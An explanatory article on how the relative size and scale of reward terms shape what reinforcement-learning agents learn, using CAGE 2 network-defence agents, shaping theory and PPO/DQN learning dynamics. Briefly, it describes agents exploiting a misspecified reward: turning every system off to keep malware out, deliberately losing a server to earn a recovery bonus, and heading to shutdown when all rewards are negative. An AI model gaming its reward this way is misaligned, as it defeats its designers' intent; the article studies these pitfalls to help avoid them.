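# How the relative size of reward terms changes what reinforcement learning agents learn, with network-defence agents as the main case

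## Rewards with several terms, and the network-defence task used to study them

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that the training code computes after every move. In a simple game it may just be the score, but in most practical tasks the designer wants several things at once, so the reward is a sum of terms whose sizes the designer picks by hand. Making one term ten times larger, such as the penalty for losing a server, may have little effect on the trained agent. It may also change the agent's behaviour, because sacrificing more of the other terms to keep the server now increases the total reward. Or the agent may learn the same behaviour sooner or later than before, or get stuck on something worse because the larger numbers disrupt learning.

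Agents that defend simulated computer networks supply much of the evidence on this question, and one simulated network, CAGE 2, supplies most of that.

### How an agent learns from reward

At each time step $t$ the agent finds itself in a state $s_t$, a description of its surroundings, and picks an action $a_t$. Its policy is the rule for picking: $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The environment then moves to a new state and hands back a reward $r_t$. When the reward has several components $c_i$, each with a weight $w_i$, it is

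$$r_t = \sum_i w_i\, c_{i,t}$$

The agent's target is the return, the sum of rewards from now to the end of the episode, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.99, a common setting, a penalty a hundred steps away is weighted at about 37 per cent of its full size.

The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it keeps to its policy, $V(s) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s]$. Nobody knows this number in advance, so many algorithms train a second neural network, the critic, to estimate it by shrinking the squared error $(V_\phi(s_t) - G_t)^2$, where $\phi$ stands for the critic's adjustable parameters. The advantage compares one action with the policy's average:

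$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. If the critic predicts a return of $-8$ and an action leads to a return of $-5$, the advantage is $+3$. An agent can therefore learn from a reward that contains only penalties, because learning depends on whether the return was better or worse than predicted.

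Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy directly. The algorithm runs the current policy for a batch of steps, records the rewards, and estimates an advantage $\hat{A}_t$ for each action by adding up the discounted rewards that followed and subtracting the critic's forecast. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. To keep any one update small, it tracks the ratio $\rho_t$ of an action's new probability to its old one and maximises

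$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

so that pushing a good action's probability up by more than a fraction $\epsilon$ earns nothing extra. The full objective subtracts the critic's error, times a coefficient, and adds a small bonus for keeping the policy random enough to explore. Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, set $\epsilon$ to 0.2, the critic's coefficient to 0.5 and the bonus's to 0.01. Rewards thus enter the update twice, through the advantage and through the critic's error, while the exploration bonus does not depend on them at all.

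A deep Q-network (DQN) has no separate policy. A single network estimates $Q(s,a)$ for every action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from a share of random moves for exploration. After each step the algorithm stores the state, action, reward and next state $s'$ in a memory. It later draws random samples from that memory and moves the estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

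$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

which it computes with an older copy of the network to keep the target steady. The reward sits in the target as a plain number, so the network has to learn to output figures as large as the returns themselves. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, trained network defenders with both algorithms. Their DQN agents kept a memory of 200,000 steps and began with entirely random moves, falling to one in two hundred.

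### The CAGE 2 network and its attackers

CAGE 2 is the second of the Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation challenges, a series of public contests. Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group gives its release date as 1 April 2022. The challenge runs on CybORG, an open-source simulator, and is set in a factory's computer network. A blue agent defends the network, a red agent attacks it, and a green agent imitates ordinary users. The green agent also sets off false alarms (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022, *Beyond CAGE*).

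The network has thirteen machines in three subnets with firewalls between them. The user subnet holds five user hosts. The enterprise subnet holds three servers and the machine the defender works from. The operational subnet holds three operational hosts and the operational server, which keeps the factory running and is the attacker's goal. An attacker cannot move directly from the user subnet to the operational subnet. According to the developer guide in *cyborg_plus_plus*, the Alan Turing Institute's corrected version of the simulator, an attacker can move from user host 1 or 2 to enterprise server 1, and from user host 3 or 4 to enterprise server 0. Both routes then pass through enterprise server 2.

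The red agent begins every episode with full control ("root access") of the remaining user host, User 0, and the blue agent can never evict it from there, so the blue agent's job is to contain it. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023), the organisers' account of the contest, divides a successful attack into five steps: find the machines on a subnet, find the services running on one of them, exploit a weakness in a service, escalate from ordinary to root access, and disrupt ("impact") the target. Exploiting a machine usually yields only limited access, which gives the blue agent a short time to respond before the red agent escalates.

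In each step the blue agent picks one of 145 actions. It can sleep, monitor the whole network, or apply one of eleven other actions to any of the thirteen machines. Analyse inspects a machine closely. Remove throws out an attacker who has not yet gained root access, and fails otherwise. Restore returns a machine to a clean state whatever access the attacker has. The remaining eight set up decoys, which are fake services that waste the attacker's time. Placing a decoy takes one step, and the attacker usually needs at least two to find out that it is fake.

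Red and blue choose their moves at the same time. If red escalates while blue tries to remove it, the escalation succeeds, but if blue restores the machine instead, the restore succeeds. Restoring is therefore more reliable than removing, but it carries a larger penalty in the reward. Blue also has incomplete information. It receives 52 bits, four per machine, and most exploits show up in them only about 95 per cent of the time. *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (2025) therefore treats the task as a partially observable decision process, in which the agent has to act on observations that do not fully reveal the state.

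The task has two main scripted attackers, B-line and Meander. B-line is given the network layout and takes the shortest route to the operational server, never touching the operational hosts. Meander starts without the layout and tries to gain root access on every machine in a subnet before moving to the next. A third script, Sleep, does nothing, which tests whether the defender can leave a healthy network alone. B-line is much faster than Meander. In the organisers' baseline results, which Wolk and colleagues reproduce, a defender that never acts loses about 219 points to B-line in 30 steps but only 39 to Meander. Over 100 steps the losses are closer, at 1,134 and 972, because by then Meander has also found the server.

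### What the defender pays for

The reward in CAGE 2 has four components.

| Event | Reward | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker has root access on a user host or operational host | −0.1 | Every step, for each machine except User 0 |
| Attacker has root access on an enterprise server or the operational server | −1 | Every step, for each machine |
| Attacker disrupts the operational server | −10 | Every step in which the disruption succeeds |
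| Defender restores a machine | −1 | Each time, whichever machine it is |

Kiely and colleagues write this as

$$R = -0.1\,(h - 1) - s - b - 10\,d$$

where $h$ and $s$ count the hosts and servers under the attacker's control, and $b$ and $d$ are 1 if the defender restored a machine or the attacker disrupted the operational server in that step, and 0 otherwise. The $-1$ inside the bracket leaves out User 0. On one point the accounts differ. The organisers' formula charges the 10 points for each successful disruption, whereas the Alan Turing Institute guide has the charge continuing until the defender restores the server, even if the attacker does not repeat the action. Under the guide's reading, a defender that leaves a disrupted server alone goes on paying 10 points a step.

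These numbers put events with no natural common unit on a single scale. One restore carries the same penalty as one step with an enterprise server in the attacker's hands, or ten steps with a user host. One step of disruption carries the same penalty as ten restores. With a discount of 0.99, and counting only the host's own penalty, restoring a user host improves the return if the attacker would otherwise have held it for eleven steps or more. But the attacker can also use a user host to reach the enterprise subnet, so the full loss from leaving it alone is more than 0.1 a step, and the agent has to learn the rest from the return. Bates and colleagues (2026) object to several of these equivalences as a source of bias.

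How much each component contributes also changes over training. Apart from disruption, a passive defender can lose at most 4.7 points a step, 0.7 for the seven hosts and 4 for the four servers. That is 470 points over 100 steps, so disruption must account for more than half of the 1,134 points that an undefended network loses to B-line. By contrast, the best entry by Wolk and colleagues, which took second place in the contest, lost 11.5 points to B-line over 100 steps, slightly more than the penalty for a single disruption. An agent at that level rarely incurs the largest penalty and learns mostly from the smaller ones.

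Designers penalise a network defender for what goes wrong because it has no winning position to reach. In a game, they can reward the agent for getting closer to a win, but a network defender starts with a network that is already almost entirely healthy. Bates and colleagues compare this with human operators, who also hear about breaches but not about the quiet days in between. The best possible score in CAGE 2 is therefore zero, which a defender gets by keeping the attacker confined to User 0 and never restoring a machine.

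Unlike the others, the restore penalty is meant to limit how often the agent interrupts people by restoring the machines they use. Without it, an agent could wipe machines all day and lose no reward. A joint report by CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, and the Alan Turing Institute describes an extreme case in which an agent whose only goal is to keep malware off every system might turn every system off. Once the designer adds a term to prevent this, the reward has at least two terms that conflict, and their relative size starts to matter.

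Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks described this reward as sparse (non-zero only under a few conditions) in 2023 and as dense (scoring many states and actions) in 2026. "Dense" fits the table better, since every machine except the defender's own and User 0 carries a penalty, although "sparse" describes what a competent defender receives, which is long stretches of zeros and small penalties.

Scores on CAGE 2 also depend on the version of the simulator. Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *CybORG++*, found that only some types of exploit reliably triggered the penalty for a compromised machine in the original version, so the reward that agents trained on differed slightly from the formula. The official fixes of August 2022 dealt with other faults, but they also changed scores. When Bates and colleagues retrained the winning agent on the patched code, its average score over 100 steps against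 B-line fell from −13.76 to −15.99. Differences of a point or two between papers may therefore be due more to the simulator version than to the agents.

### Three changes to keep apart

A designer who is unhappy with the CAGE 2 reward can alter it in three ways, and published work does not always separate them.

One way to change the reward is to rescale it, multiplying every term by the same positive number. A factor of ten raises the penalty for disruption from 10 to 100, and the penalties for a lost server and a restore from 1 to 10 each. The disruption penalty is still ten times the restore penalty, and the ratios between all the other terms are also unchanged.

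Another way is to change the ratios. If the penalty for a step of disruption is 100 and the penalty for a restore is still 1, the agent should accept up to a hundred restores to prevent one step of disruption, rather than the previous ten. The designer in the opening question did this, but also made the rewards larger overall, at least whenever disruption occurs. The agent's new behaviour could therefore come from the new priorities or from the effect of larger numbers on learning. To separate these effects, an experiment has to vary the ratios and the overall size independently, as Bates and colleagues set out to do in 2023 by rescaling the penalties both evenly and unevenly.

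The last is to split the sum into objectives. Instead of adding the components at every step, the designer keeps, say, security, continuity of service and the cost of restoring as separate streams of reward, perhaps with a critic for each, and combines them later. Splitting need not change anything. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so if $V_i$ is the value of component $i$ alone, then

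$$V(s) = \sum_i w_i V_i(s)$$

and adding the parts back together with their original weights recovers the original value. Priorities shift only if something happens to the parts in between, for instance if the algorithm divides each stream by its own standard deviation, or if the rule that combines them is not a weighted sum.

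## Which changes to a reward alter the best policy and which do not

The best policy for a given reward, usually called the optimal policy, is the one with the highest expected return. A change to the reward alters the best policy only if another policy then has the highest expected return. For several common changes, a few lines of algebra are enough to determine whether this can happen.

### Multiplying every reward by the same number

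Suppose a designer multiplies every reward by a positive number $k$. The factor comes out of the sum:

$$G'_t = k r_t + \gamma k r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 k r_{t+2} + \dots = k\,G_t$$

Multiplying every reward by a positive number $k$ multiplies the expected return of every policy by $k$, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The same holds for single actions. *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence Exam Prep 4 Solutions*, a set of worked answers for a university course, gives an example with a factor of ten. Every $Q(s,a)$ grows tenfold, so the action with the highest value stays the same. The number has to be positive because zero would make all policies tie and a negative number would reverse their order.

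In CAGE 2, multiplying the original penalties of 0.1, 1, 1 and 10 by ten does not change the best policy. However, a neural network may not find that policy, and the size of the penalties affects how it learns.

Changing the sizes of rewards can alter the best policy even if their order stays the same. Squaring the CAGE 2 penalties gives 0.01, 1, 1 and 100, which keeps them in order from mild to severe, but one step of disruption now counts as much as a hundred restores instead of ten.

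### Adding the same number to every reward

Now suppose the designer adds a constant $u$ to every reward. In a task that never ends, each policy's return rises by

$$u + \gamma u + \gamma^2 u + \dots = \frac{u}{1-\gamma}$$

and the ranking stays as it was. An episode of fixed length $T$ gives the same result with a smaller sum, $u(1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$. CAGE 2 belongs here, since the defender cannot cut an episode short. Over 100 steps at a discount of 0.99, a bonus of 1 on every step adds about 63.4 to the return whatever the defender does.

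If a designer adds a constant bonus $u$ to every reward and the agent can end the episode, the total bonus depends on how many steps the agent's policy takes. Suppose an agent is standing at an exit worth 100 points in a world with no other rewards. Without the bonus, it should leave. With the bonus, leaving is worth $100 + u$ and staying forever is worth $u/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount. If the discount is 0.5 and the bonus is 1, leaving is worth 101 and staying is worth 2, so the agent should still leave. If the discount is 0.99 and the bonus is 2, leaving is worth 102 and staying is worth 200, so the agent should never leave. Adding 1 makes no difference in a similar grid in the exam answers, because the grid's discount of 0.5 keeps the value of staying very small.

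A negative constant has the opposite effect. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) describes the extreme case, taken from earlier work by Martin and others: if every reward is negative except for a zero in a shutdown state, an optimal agent that knows its environment goes straight to shutdown. The CAGE 2 reward consists only of penalties, so a designer should be careful about adding early endings to it. If the training code stopped each episode at the first disruption to save computing time, the defender would lose 10 points for that disruption but avoid every later penalty.

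An agent that exits misses the constant $u$ on every later step, a discounted total of $\gamma u + \gamma^2 u + \dots = \gamma u/(1-\gamma)$. The designer can restore the original ranking of policies by adding this total to the exit reward.

### Adding rewards that cancel out

Designers often add small extra rewards to guide an agent towards a distant goal, a practice called reward shaping. A carelessly chosen bonus can change the best policy. Suppose the designer gives the CAGE 2 defender 5 points each time it recovers an enterprise server. Perfect defence still scores zero, but a defender could repeatedly let the attacker take the server, lose 1 point for a step without the server and 1 for restoring it, and gain 3 points overall each time. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known faults in shaping to bonuses that lack one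 particular form.

To get that form, the designer assigns every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential. The extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is then

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a trajectory of $T$ steps the extra rewards add up to

$$\left(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\right) + \left(\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\right) + \dots = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

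Every potential between the first and the last appears twice, with a plus sign when the agent enters the state and a minus sign when it leaves, so the two cancel. If the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ goes to zero. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which depends on the starting state and not on the agent's actions. The cancellation also holds for an agent that sees only part of the state, like the CAGE 2 defender, as long as the simulator computes the potentials from the true state.

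The server bonus can take this form if the potential is −5 while the attacker holds the server and 0 otherwise. At a discount of 0.99, the defender receives −4.95 when the server falls, +0.05 for each further step without it, and +5 on recovering it. Discounted back to the step when the server fell, these rewards add up to zero however long the attacker held it. The defender no longer gains by losing the server on purpose, but it still receives a large penalty as soon as the server falls.

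In episodes that end, the designer has to set the potential of the final state to zero. Otherwise part of that potential stays in the return, and the agent gains by finishing in a state with a high potential. Adding a constant $u$ to every reward can change the best policy for the same reason. It is equivalent to shaping with a potential of $-u/(1-\gamma)$ in every state, and if the episode ends before discounting has shrunk that potential to zero, part of it stays in the return.

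*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) also shows the converse, that any change to the reward other than positive scaling or adding a potential-based term may make a suboptimal policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment. A designer who does can safely make other changes, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the earlier result by characterising the full set of changes that preserve optimal policies. The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975.

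According to the same notes, if the potential equals the value function, the value of every state under the modified reward becomes zero. If that value function is the optimal one, the best action in any state has an expected immediate reward of zero and every worse action has a negative one, so the agent only needs to look one step ahead. The optimal values are not known before training, but using a rough estimate of them as the potential can still give the agent earlier feedback about distant losses without changing the best policy.

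*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mannion, Devlin, Mason and colleagues, 2017) examines the question for rewards that keep a separate number for each objective. By the same algebra, if each component has its own potential, its return shifts by a fixed amount, so a policy that was better on that component remains better on it.

### Changing the ratios

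Changing the ratio between two components carries no such guarantee. Write $J_i(\pi)$ for the expected discounted total of component $i$ when the agent follows policy $\pi$ from the start. The expected return of the policy is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_i w_i\,J_i(\pi)$$

For any one policy, the totals $J_i(\pi)$ are fixed numbers, so its return plotted against one of the weights is a straight line. The best policy at a given weight is the one whose line is highest there. As the weight grows, that policy stays the best until another policy's line crosses above it.

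In a simplified example, a network defender chooses among three policies, rewards are not discounted, and the only penalties are for restores and disruption. The restore penalty stays at 1 while the designer varies the disruption penalty.

| Policy | Restores | Steps of disruption | Return at penalty 1 | At 10 | At 14 | At 16 | At 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | 1 | 3 | −4 | −31 | −43 | −49 | −301 |
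| Moderate | 5 | 1 | −6 | −15 | −19 | −21 | −105 |
| Strict | 20 | 0 | −20 | −20 | −20 | −20 | −20 |

The relaxed policy is best when the disruption penalty is below 2, the moderate one between 2 and 15, and the strict one above 15. Raising the penalty from 3 to 14 therefore does not change the best policy, but raising it from 14 to 16 switches the best policy from moderate to strict, which quadruples the number of restores. A real task has far more policies and so more thresholds, often closer together, but the best policy still changes in jumps when there are finitely many states and actions.

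These thresholds depend only on the ratios between the weights, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number does not change the ranking of policies. The CAGE 2 reward has four components, so the designer has three ratios to set.

The size of a jump is hard to foresee, but its direction is not. Suppose policy $\pi$ is best at disruption penalty $w$ and $\pi'$ is best at a higher penalty $w'$, with everything else fixed. Let $D$ and $D'$ be their expected discounted amounts of disruption, and $C$ and $C'$ their other losses. Each policy loses least at its own penalty, so

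$$C + wD \le C' + wD' \qquad\text{and}\qquad C' + w'D' \le C + w'D$$

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling leaves $(w'-w)D' \le (w'-w)D$, and hence $D' \le D$. Raising only the penalty on disruption can therefore never make more disruption optimal. If a trained defender allows more disruption after such a change, measured with the discounting used in training, then training failed to find the best policy in at least one of the two cases.

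### A grid world with known thresholds

The chapter *Making Complex Decisions* in Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence has a small example with known thresholds, the reward values at which the best policy changes. An agent starts at the bottom left of a grid four squares wide and three high, with a wall in one square. The top right square is an exit worth +1, and the square just below it is an exit worth −1. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and to each side with probability 0.1, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. Rewards are not discounted. Every square other than the exits carries the same small reward, which the chapter varies while keeping the exit rewards fixed.

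| Reward per step | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Head for the nearest exit, even if it is the one worth −1 |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to +1 and accept the risk of slipping into −1 |
| −0.04 | From the bottom row, go the long way round, away from −1 |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Take no risk at all |
| Above 0 | Never leave |

The six other optimal policies counted in the chapter fall in gaps between the printed ranges. The two lower figures are also slightly off. Solving the equations for the grid shows that the best policy switches at about −1.6497 and −0.4526. The table correctly describes the behaviour on either side of these values.

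When the step reward is between −0.0221 and 0, the best policy is extremely cautious. In the square beside the −1 exit, the agent repeatedly walks into the opposite wall until it slips sideways, up or down. Any other move from that square risks ending in the −1 exit, and the step penalty is small enough that waiting is better than taking that risk.

With a step reward of −0.04, the agent in the third square of the bottom row has two options of nearly equal value. It can turn back left and go round the wall, or move up past the −1 exit. *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021) calculates the value of going left as 0.6511 and of going up as 0.6323, leaving out the current step's own reward. The route round the wall takes more steps, so a slightly larger step penalty makes going up the better choice.

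The grid also shows the difference between three changes to a reward that designers tend to confuse. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten, so that each step gives −0.4 and the exits give +10 and −10, the agent should still go the long way round. If the designer multiplies only the step reward by ten, the agent should take the risky shortcut. If the designer instead adds 0.05 to every reward, including those at the exits, each step gives +0.01, so the agent should stay on the grid forever.

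### When restoring a machine is worth its penalty

The same reasoning lies behind the eleven-step threshold for restoring a user host in CAGE 2, where a restore carries a penalty of 1 and a lost user host 0.1 a step. Counting only those two penalties, a restore that spares the defender $n$ steps of the host penalty saves

$$0.1\left(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}\right) = 0.1\,\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}$$

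At a discount of 0.99 this equals $10\,(1 - 0.99^n)$. It reaches 1 when $0.99^n = 0.9$, which gives $n = \ln 0.9 / \ln 0.99 \approx 10.5$, so it takes eleven whole steps.

Multiplying both penalties by ten leaves the break-even point at 10.5 steps. But if the restore penalty rises to 10 while the host penalty stays at 0.1, then by this calculation the defender should never restore a user host, however long the attacker would stay, because the saving $10\,(1 - 0.99^n)$ approaches 10 as $n$ grows but never reaches it. These penalties come from one of the reward sets that Bates and colleagues tested in 2023, which multiplied the penalties of 1 and 10 by ten and left the penalty of 0.1 unchanged.

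| Restore penalty divided by host penalty | Steps needed to break even at discount 0.99 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5.1 |
| 10 (original CAGE 2) | 10.5 |
| 20 | 22.2 |
| 50 | 69.0 |
| 90 | 229.1 |
| 100 or more | Never |

The ceiling of 100 comes from the discount, since $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. Without discounting, a restore at a ratio of 100 would break even after a hundred steps. With a discount of 0.9, the ceiling drops to 10, and even the original restore penalty would be too high. A designer therefore cannot set the exchange rate between restores and lost hosts through the weights alone. Episode length matters too, because 100 steps leave room for at most 6.3 points of savings on one host, and a restore at the original penalty cannot break even in the last ten steps of the episode.

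The defender is often unsure whether the attacker holds the host. If the probability that it does is one half, the expected saving from a restore halves. This has the same effect as doubling the restore penalty, and moves the break-even point from 10.5 steps to 22.2. At a probability of one in ten or less, the restore never breaks even.

Rewarding good steps can also move this threshold. In another experiment, Bates and colleagues replaced every reward of zero with a small positive one, 0.1 in one version and 1 in the other, and kept the penalties as they were. Steps with a penalty receive no bonus, so this is not a constant shift. With a bonus of 0.1, a step with a lost user host is 0.2 worse than a clean step instead of 0.1, and a step with a restore is 1.1 worse instead of 1. The break-even point falls from 10.5 steps to about 5.6. With a bonus of 1, it falls to about 1.8, so the defender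 should restore far more readily.

All of these figures leave out the attacker's route onward to the enterprise servers, which is the main reason to restore a user host. Suppose an attacker left alone would take an enterprise server five steps later and hold it for ten steps. At the original penalty of 1 a step, the discounted loss is about 9.1 points, so an 11 per cent chance of preventing it justifies a restore, even before counting any penalty for the host itself. In the reward set from 2023, the server penalty and the restore penalty both rose tenfold, so 11 per cent is still enough. Those ratios remove the direct reason to restore a user host but not the reason to contain the attacker. If the designer had raised only the restore penalty to 10, then even being certain to save the server for those ten steps would not have justified a restore, though the prospect of also preventing disruption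 might have.

The calculation also favours the restore by assuming that the host stays safe for $n$ steps afterwards. The attacker still has User 0 and can attack the same host again, taking as few as two steps to exploit it and escalate to root access. A restore that protects the host for only two steps saves about 0.2 points of host penalty but incurs a penalty of 1. If the attacker returns immediately, nearly all the value of restoring a user host comes from delaying the attack on the servers.

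## Why the overall size of rewards affects learning

Multiplying every CAGE 2 penalty by ten leaves the best policy unchanged. But the agent searches for that policy by adjusting the parameters of a neural network in small steps, and the size of the rewards affects the size and sometimes the direction of those steps. Some parts of a learning algorithm cancel the factor of ten and others do not, so the effect depends on the implementation.

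### A tenfold change in PPO

An untrained critic outputs values close to zero. If the first episodes have a return of −8, its error is about 8 and its squared error is about 64. With rewards ten times larger, the error is about 80 and the squared error is about 6,400, a hundred times as large.

The optimiser works from the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. For a squared error this is $2(V-G)\nabla V$, so at first an error ten times larger makes the gradient ten times larger. The difference grows during training because the parameters in the critic's last layer have to grow about tenfold to produce outputs ten times larger, and the gradients for the earlier layers are multiplied by those parameters. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) showed in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that, under plain gradient descent, updates to the earlier layers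 grow with the square of the targets, so doubling the targets quadruples the updates.

The policy is better protected, because most PPO code normalises the advantages. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which $\mu_A$ and $\sigma_A$ are the mean and standard deviation of the advantages in a batch and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

$$\tilde{A}_t = \frac{\hat{A}_t - \mu_A}{\sigma_A + \delta}$$

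Dividing advantages by their standard deviation turns 3, −1 and −2 into 1.39, −0.46 and −0.93, and it turns 30, −10 and −20 into the same values. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) proves the equivalent result for policy-gradient agents that normalise their returns. The tenfold difference cancels completely only if the critic's estimates have also grown tenfold. Until those estimates catch up with the larger returns, the advantages are less accurate, and dividing by their standard deviation does not correct that.

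Normalising the advantages also keeps the size of the rewards from changing the relative weight of PPO's entropy bonus, which encourages exploration and has a fixed coefficient. Without normalisation, rewards ten times larger make the bonus count for a tenth as much, and the agent may stop exploring too early. Rewards ten times smaller make it count for ten times as much, and the policy may stay close to random.

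Gradient clipping can make the policy's updates depend on reward size again. To prevent very large updates, many implementations limit the length (norm) of the whole gradient, which includes both the policy's and the critic's parts. Suppose the limit is 0.5, the policy's part has length 1 and the critic's has length 4. If the two networks have separate parameters, the combined length is $\sqrt{1^2+4^2} \approx 4.1$, so clipping divides both parts by about 8 and reduces the policy's to about 0.12. If the critic's part grows to 40 while the policy's stays at 1, clipping reduces the policy's part to about 0.0125.

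Next the gradient goes to an optimiser, usually Adam, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,\frac{\hat{m}}{\sqrt{\hat{v}} + \delta}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $\hat{m}$ a running average of the gradient and $\hat{v}$ a running average of its square. A gradient ten times larger raises both $\hat{m}$ and $\sqrt{\hat{v}}$ tenfold, so the step stays the same. *Return-based Scaling* (Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2021) checked this on twelve Atari games. Losses above about 1 led to updates of roughly equal size, but smaller losses led to smaller updates, because $\delta$ then makes up more of the denominator. Adam therefore protects better against rewards that are too large than against rewards that are too small. It would also undo the clipping in the example above if clipping shrank the policy's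 gradient by the same factor in every batch. Clipping does harm when the factor varies from batch to batch, or when it makes gradients so small that $\delta$ matters.

If Adam moves each parameter by about the same amount whatever the reward scale, the critic takes longer to move its estimate from 0 to −80 than from 0 to −8. Schaul and colleagues saw this delay in the Atari game *Skiing*, which has a large penalty at every step. Their agent took up to 500 million frames to learn an accurate average value estimate. When they started the critic's output near the average return, the agent began improving sooner and passed human level in under 2 billion frames.

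Large updates can also disable parts of the network. The output of a tanh unit levels off at −1 and 1, and a unit far into either flat region has almost no gradient to learn from. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs zero for any negative input. If a large update makes its input negative for all the data, the unit stops learning and is called a dead unit.

### The same change in DQN

DQN has no entropy bonus, and reward scale does not affect how it picks the action with the highest estimate or how often it moves at random. Reward scale does affect how the network learns those estimates. In a new network, the target for a CAGE 2 step with a disruption is about −10. Multiplying the rewards by ten changes the target to about −100 and raises the squared error from 100 to 10,000. Small rewards can be smaller than the random variation in a new network's outputs, which is typically about 0.01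 according to Schaul and colleagues. If a designer divides the CAGE 2 penalties by 100, the penalty for a lost user host drops to 0.001, a tenth of that variation. The network then has to remove the random differences between its estimates for different actions before its ranking of the actions reflects that penalty.

### Two experiments on reward scale

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) tested reward scale as one of several overlooked settings that make results hard to reproduce. They used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm for continuous actions such as the forces in a robot's joints. DDPG trains a network to estimate $Q$ and adjusts the policy to increase that estimate. Earlier papers had often multiplied DDPG's rewards by 0.1 without much explanation. Henderson and colleagues tried a range of scaling factors on two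 simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, with five runs for each setting.

Very small factors worsened performance on both robots, and on HalfCheetah the agent failed to learn at factors below 0.01. Factors of 1 and 10 often worked well, but the best factor depended on the robot and on whether the network used layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. The smaller differences may be partly due to chance, though chance is a less likely explanation for the complete failure to learn. In the same paper, the team ran another algorithm ten times with identical settings, split the runs into two groups of five, and got learning curves that differed significantly ($p = 0.0016$).

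Wu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *ANS*, looked for the cause in ReLU networks. They trained DDPG and advantage actor-critic (A2C), a simpler relative of PPO, on simulated robots. They multiplied the critic's rewards by $c$, then divided its estimates by $c$ before passing them to the policy. The policy received signals of the original size, so any effect had to come from the critic's learning.

Wu and colleagues also counted the units that output zero for every sample in a batch, as a sign of dead units. Setting the learning rate too high produced more of these, as expected, while raising the reward scale tended to produce fewer. On the walking robot Walker2d, A2C with rewards halved had more inactive units than at larger scales and never reached a good policy. Their explanation is that smaller targets require smaller positive outputs, so training lowers the units' inputs and pushes some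 of them below zero permanently.

The result also shows that rescaling rewards is different from changing the learning rate. Suppose the critic predicts −5 and the return is −8, so the update lowers the prediction. If the designer halves the rewards, the return becomes −4 and the update raises the prediction. A lower learning rate would only make the original step smaller.

Dead units cannot fully explain this effect, though. Leaky ReLU, which keeps a slight slope for negative inputs and so cannot die, was still sensitive to reward scale and performed worse than ordinary ReLU. Wu and colleagues concluded that scaling rewards by a factor of 5 or 10 usually does no harm to such networks, but warned that much larger factors can prevent convergence.

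### PopArt and return-based scaling

A designer can search for a good factor by hand, but the size of returns changes as the agent improves. Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed a method called PopArt that adjusts the scale during training. The critic's last layer produces a normalised value $n(s) = w^\top h(s) + b$, where $h(s)$ is the output of the layers before it, and the actual estimate is

$$v(s) = \sigma\,n(s) + \mu$$

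After each new target $G$, PopArt updates the running mean $\mu$, the running mean square $\nu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$, with a step size $\beta$:

$$\mu' = (1-\beta)\mu + \beta G, \qquad \nu' = (1-\beta)\nu + \beta G^2, \qquad \sigma' = \sqrt{\nu' - \mu'^2}$$

The critic then learns from the normalised target $(G-\mu')/\sigma'$. But changing $\mu$ and $\sigma$ alone would change the estimate for every state at once, including those that were already right. PopArt therefore corrects the last layer at the same time:

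$$w' = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,w, \qquad b' = \frac{\sigma b + \mu - \mu'}{\sigma'}$$

Substituting these into $\sigma' n'(s) + \mu'$ gives $\sigma n(s) + \mu$, so the estimates don't change. For example, if $\mu$ goes from 0 to −50 and $\sigma$ from 1 to 10, the normalised value of a state estimated at −8 changes from −8 to 4.2, but its estimate is still $10 \times 4.2 - 50 = -8$. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) extended the method to actor-critic agents by also normalising the policy gradient.

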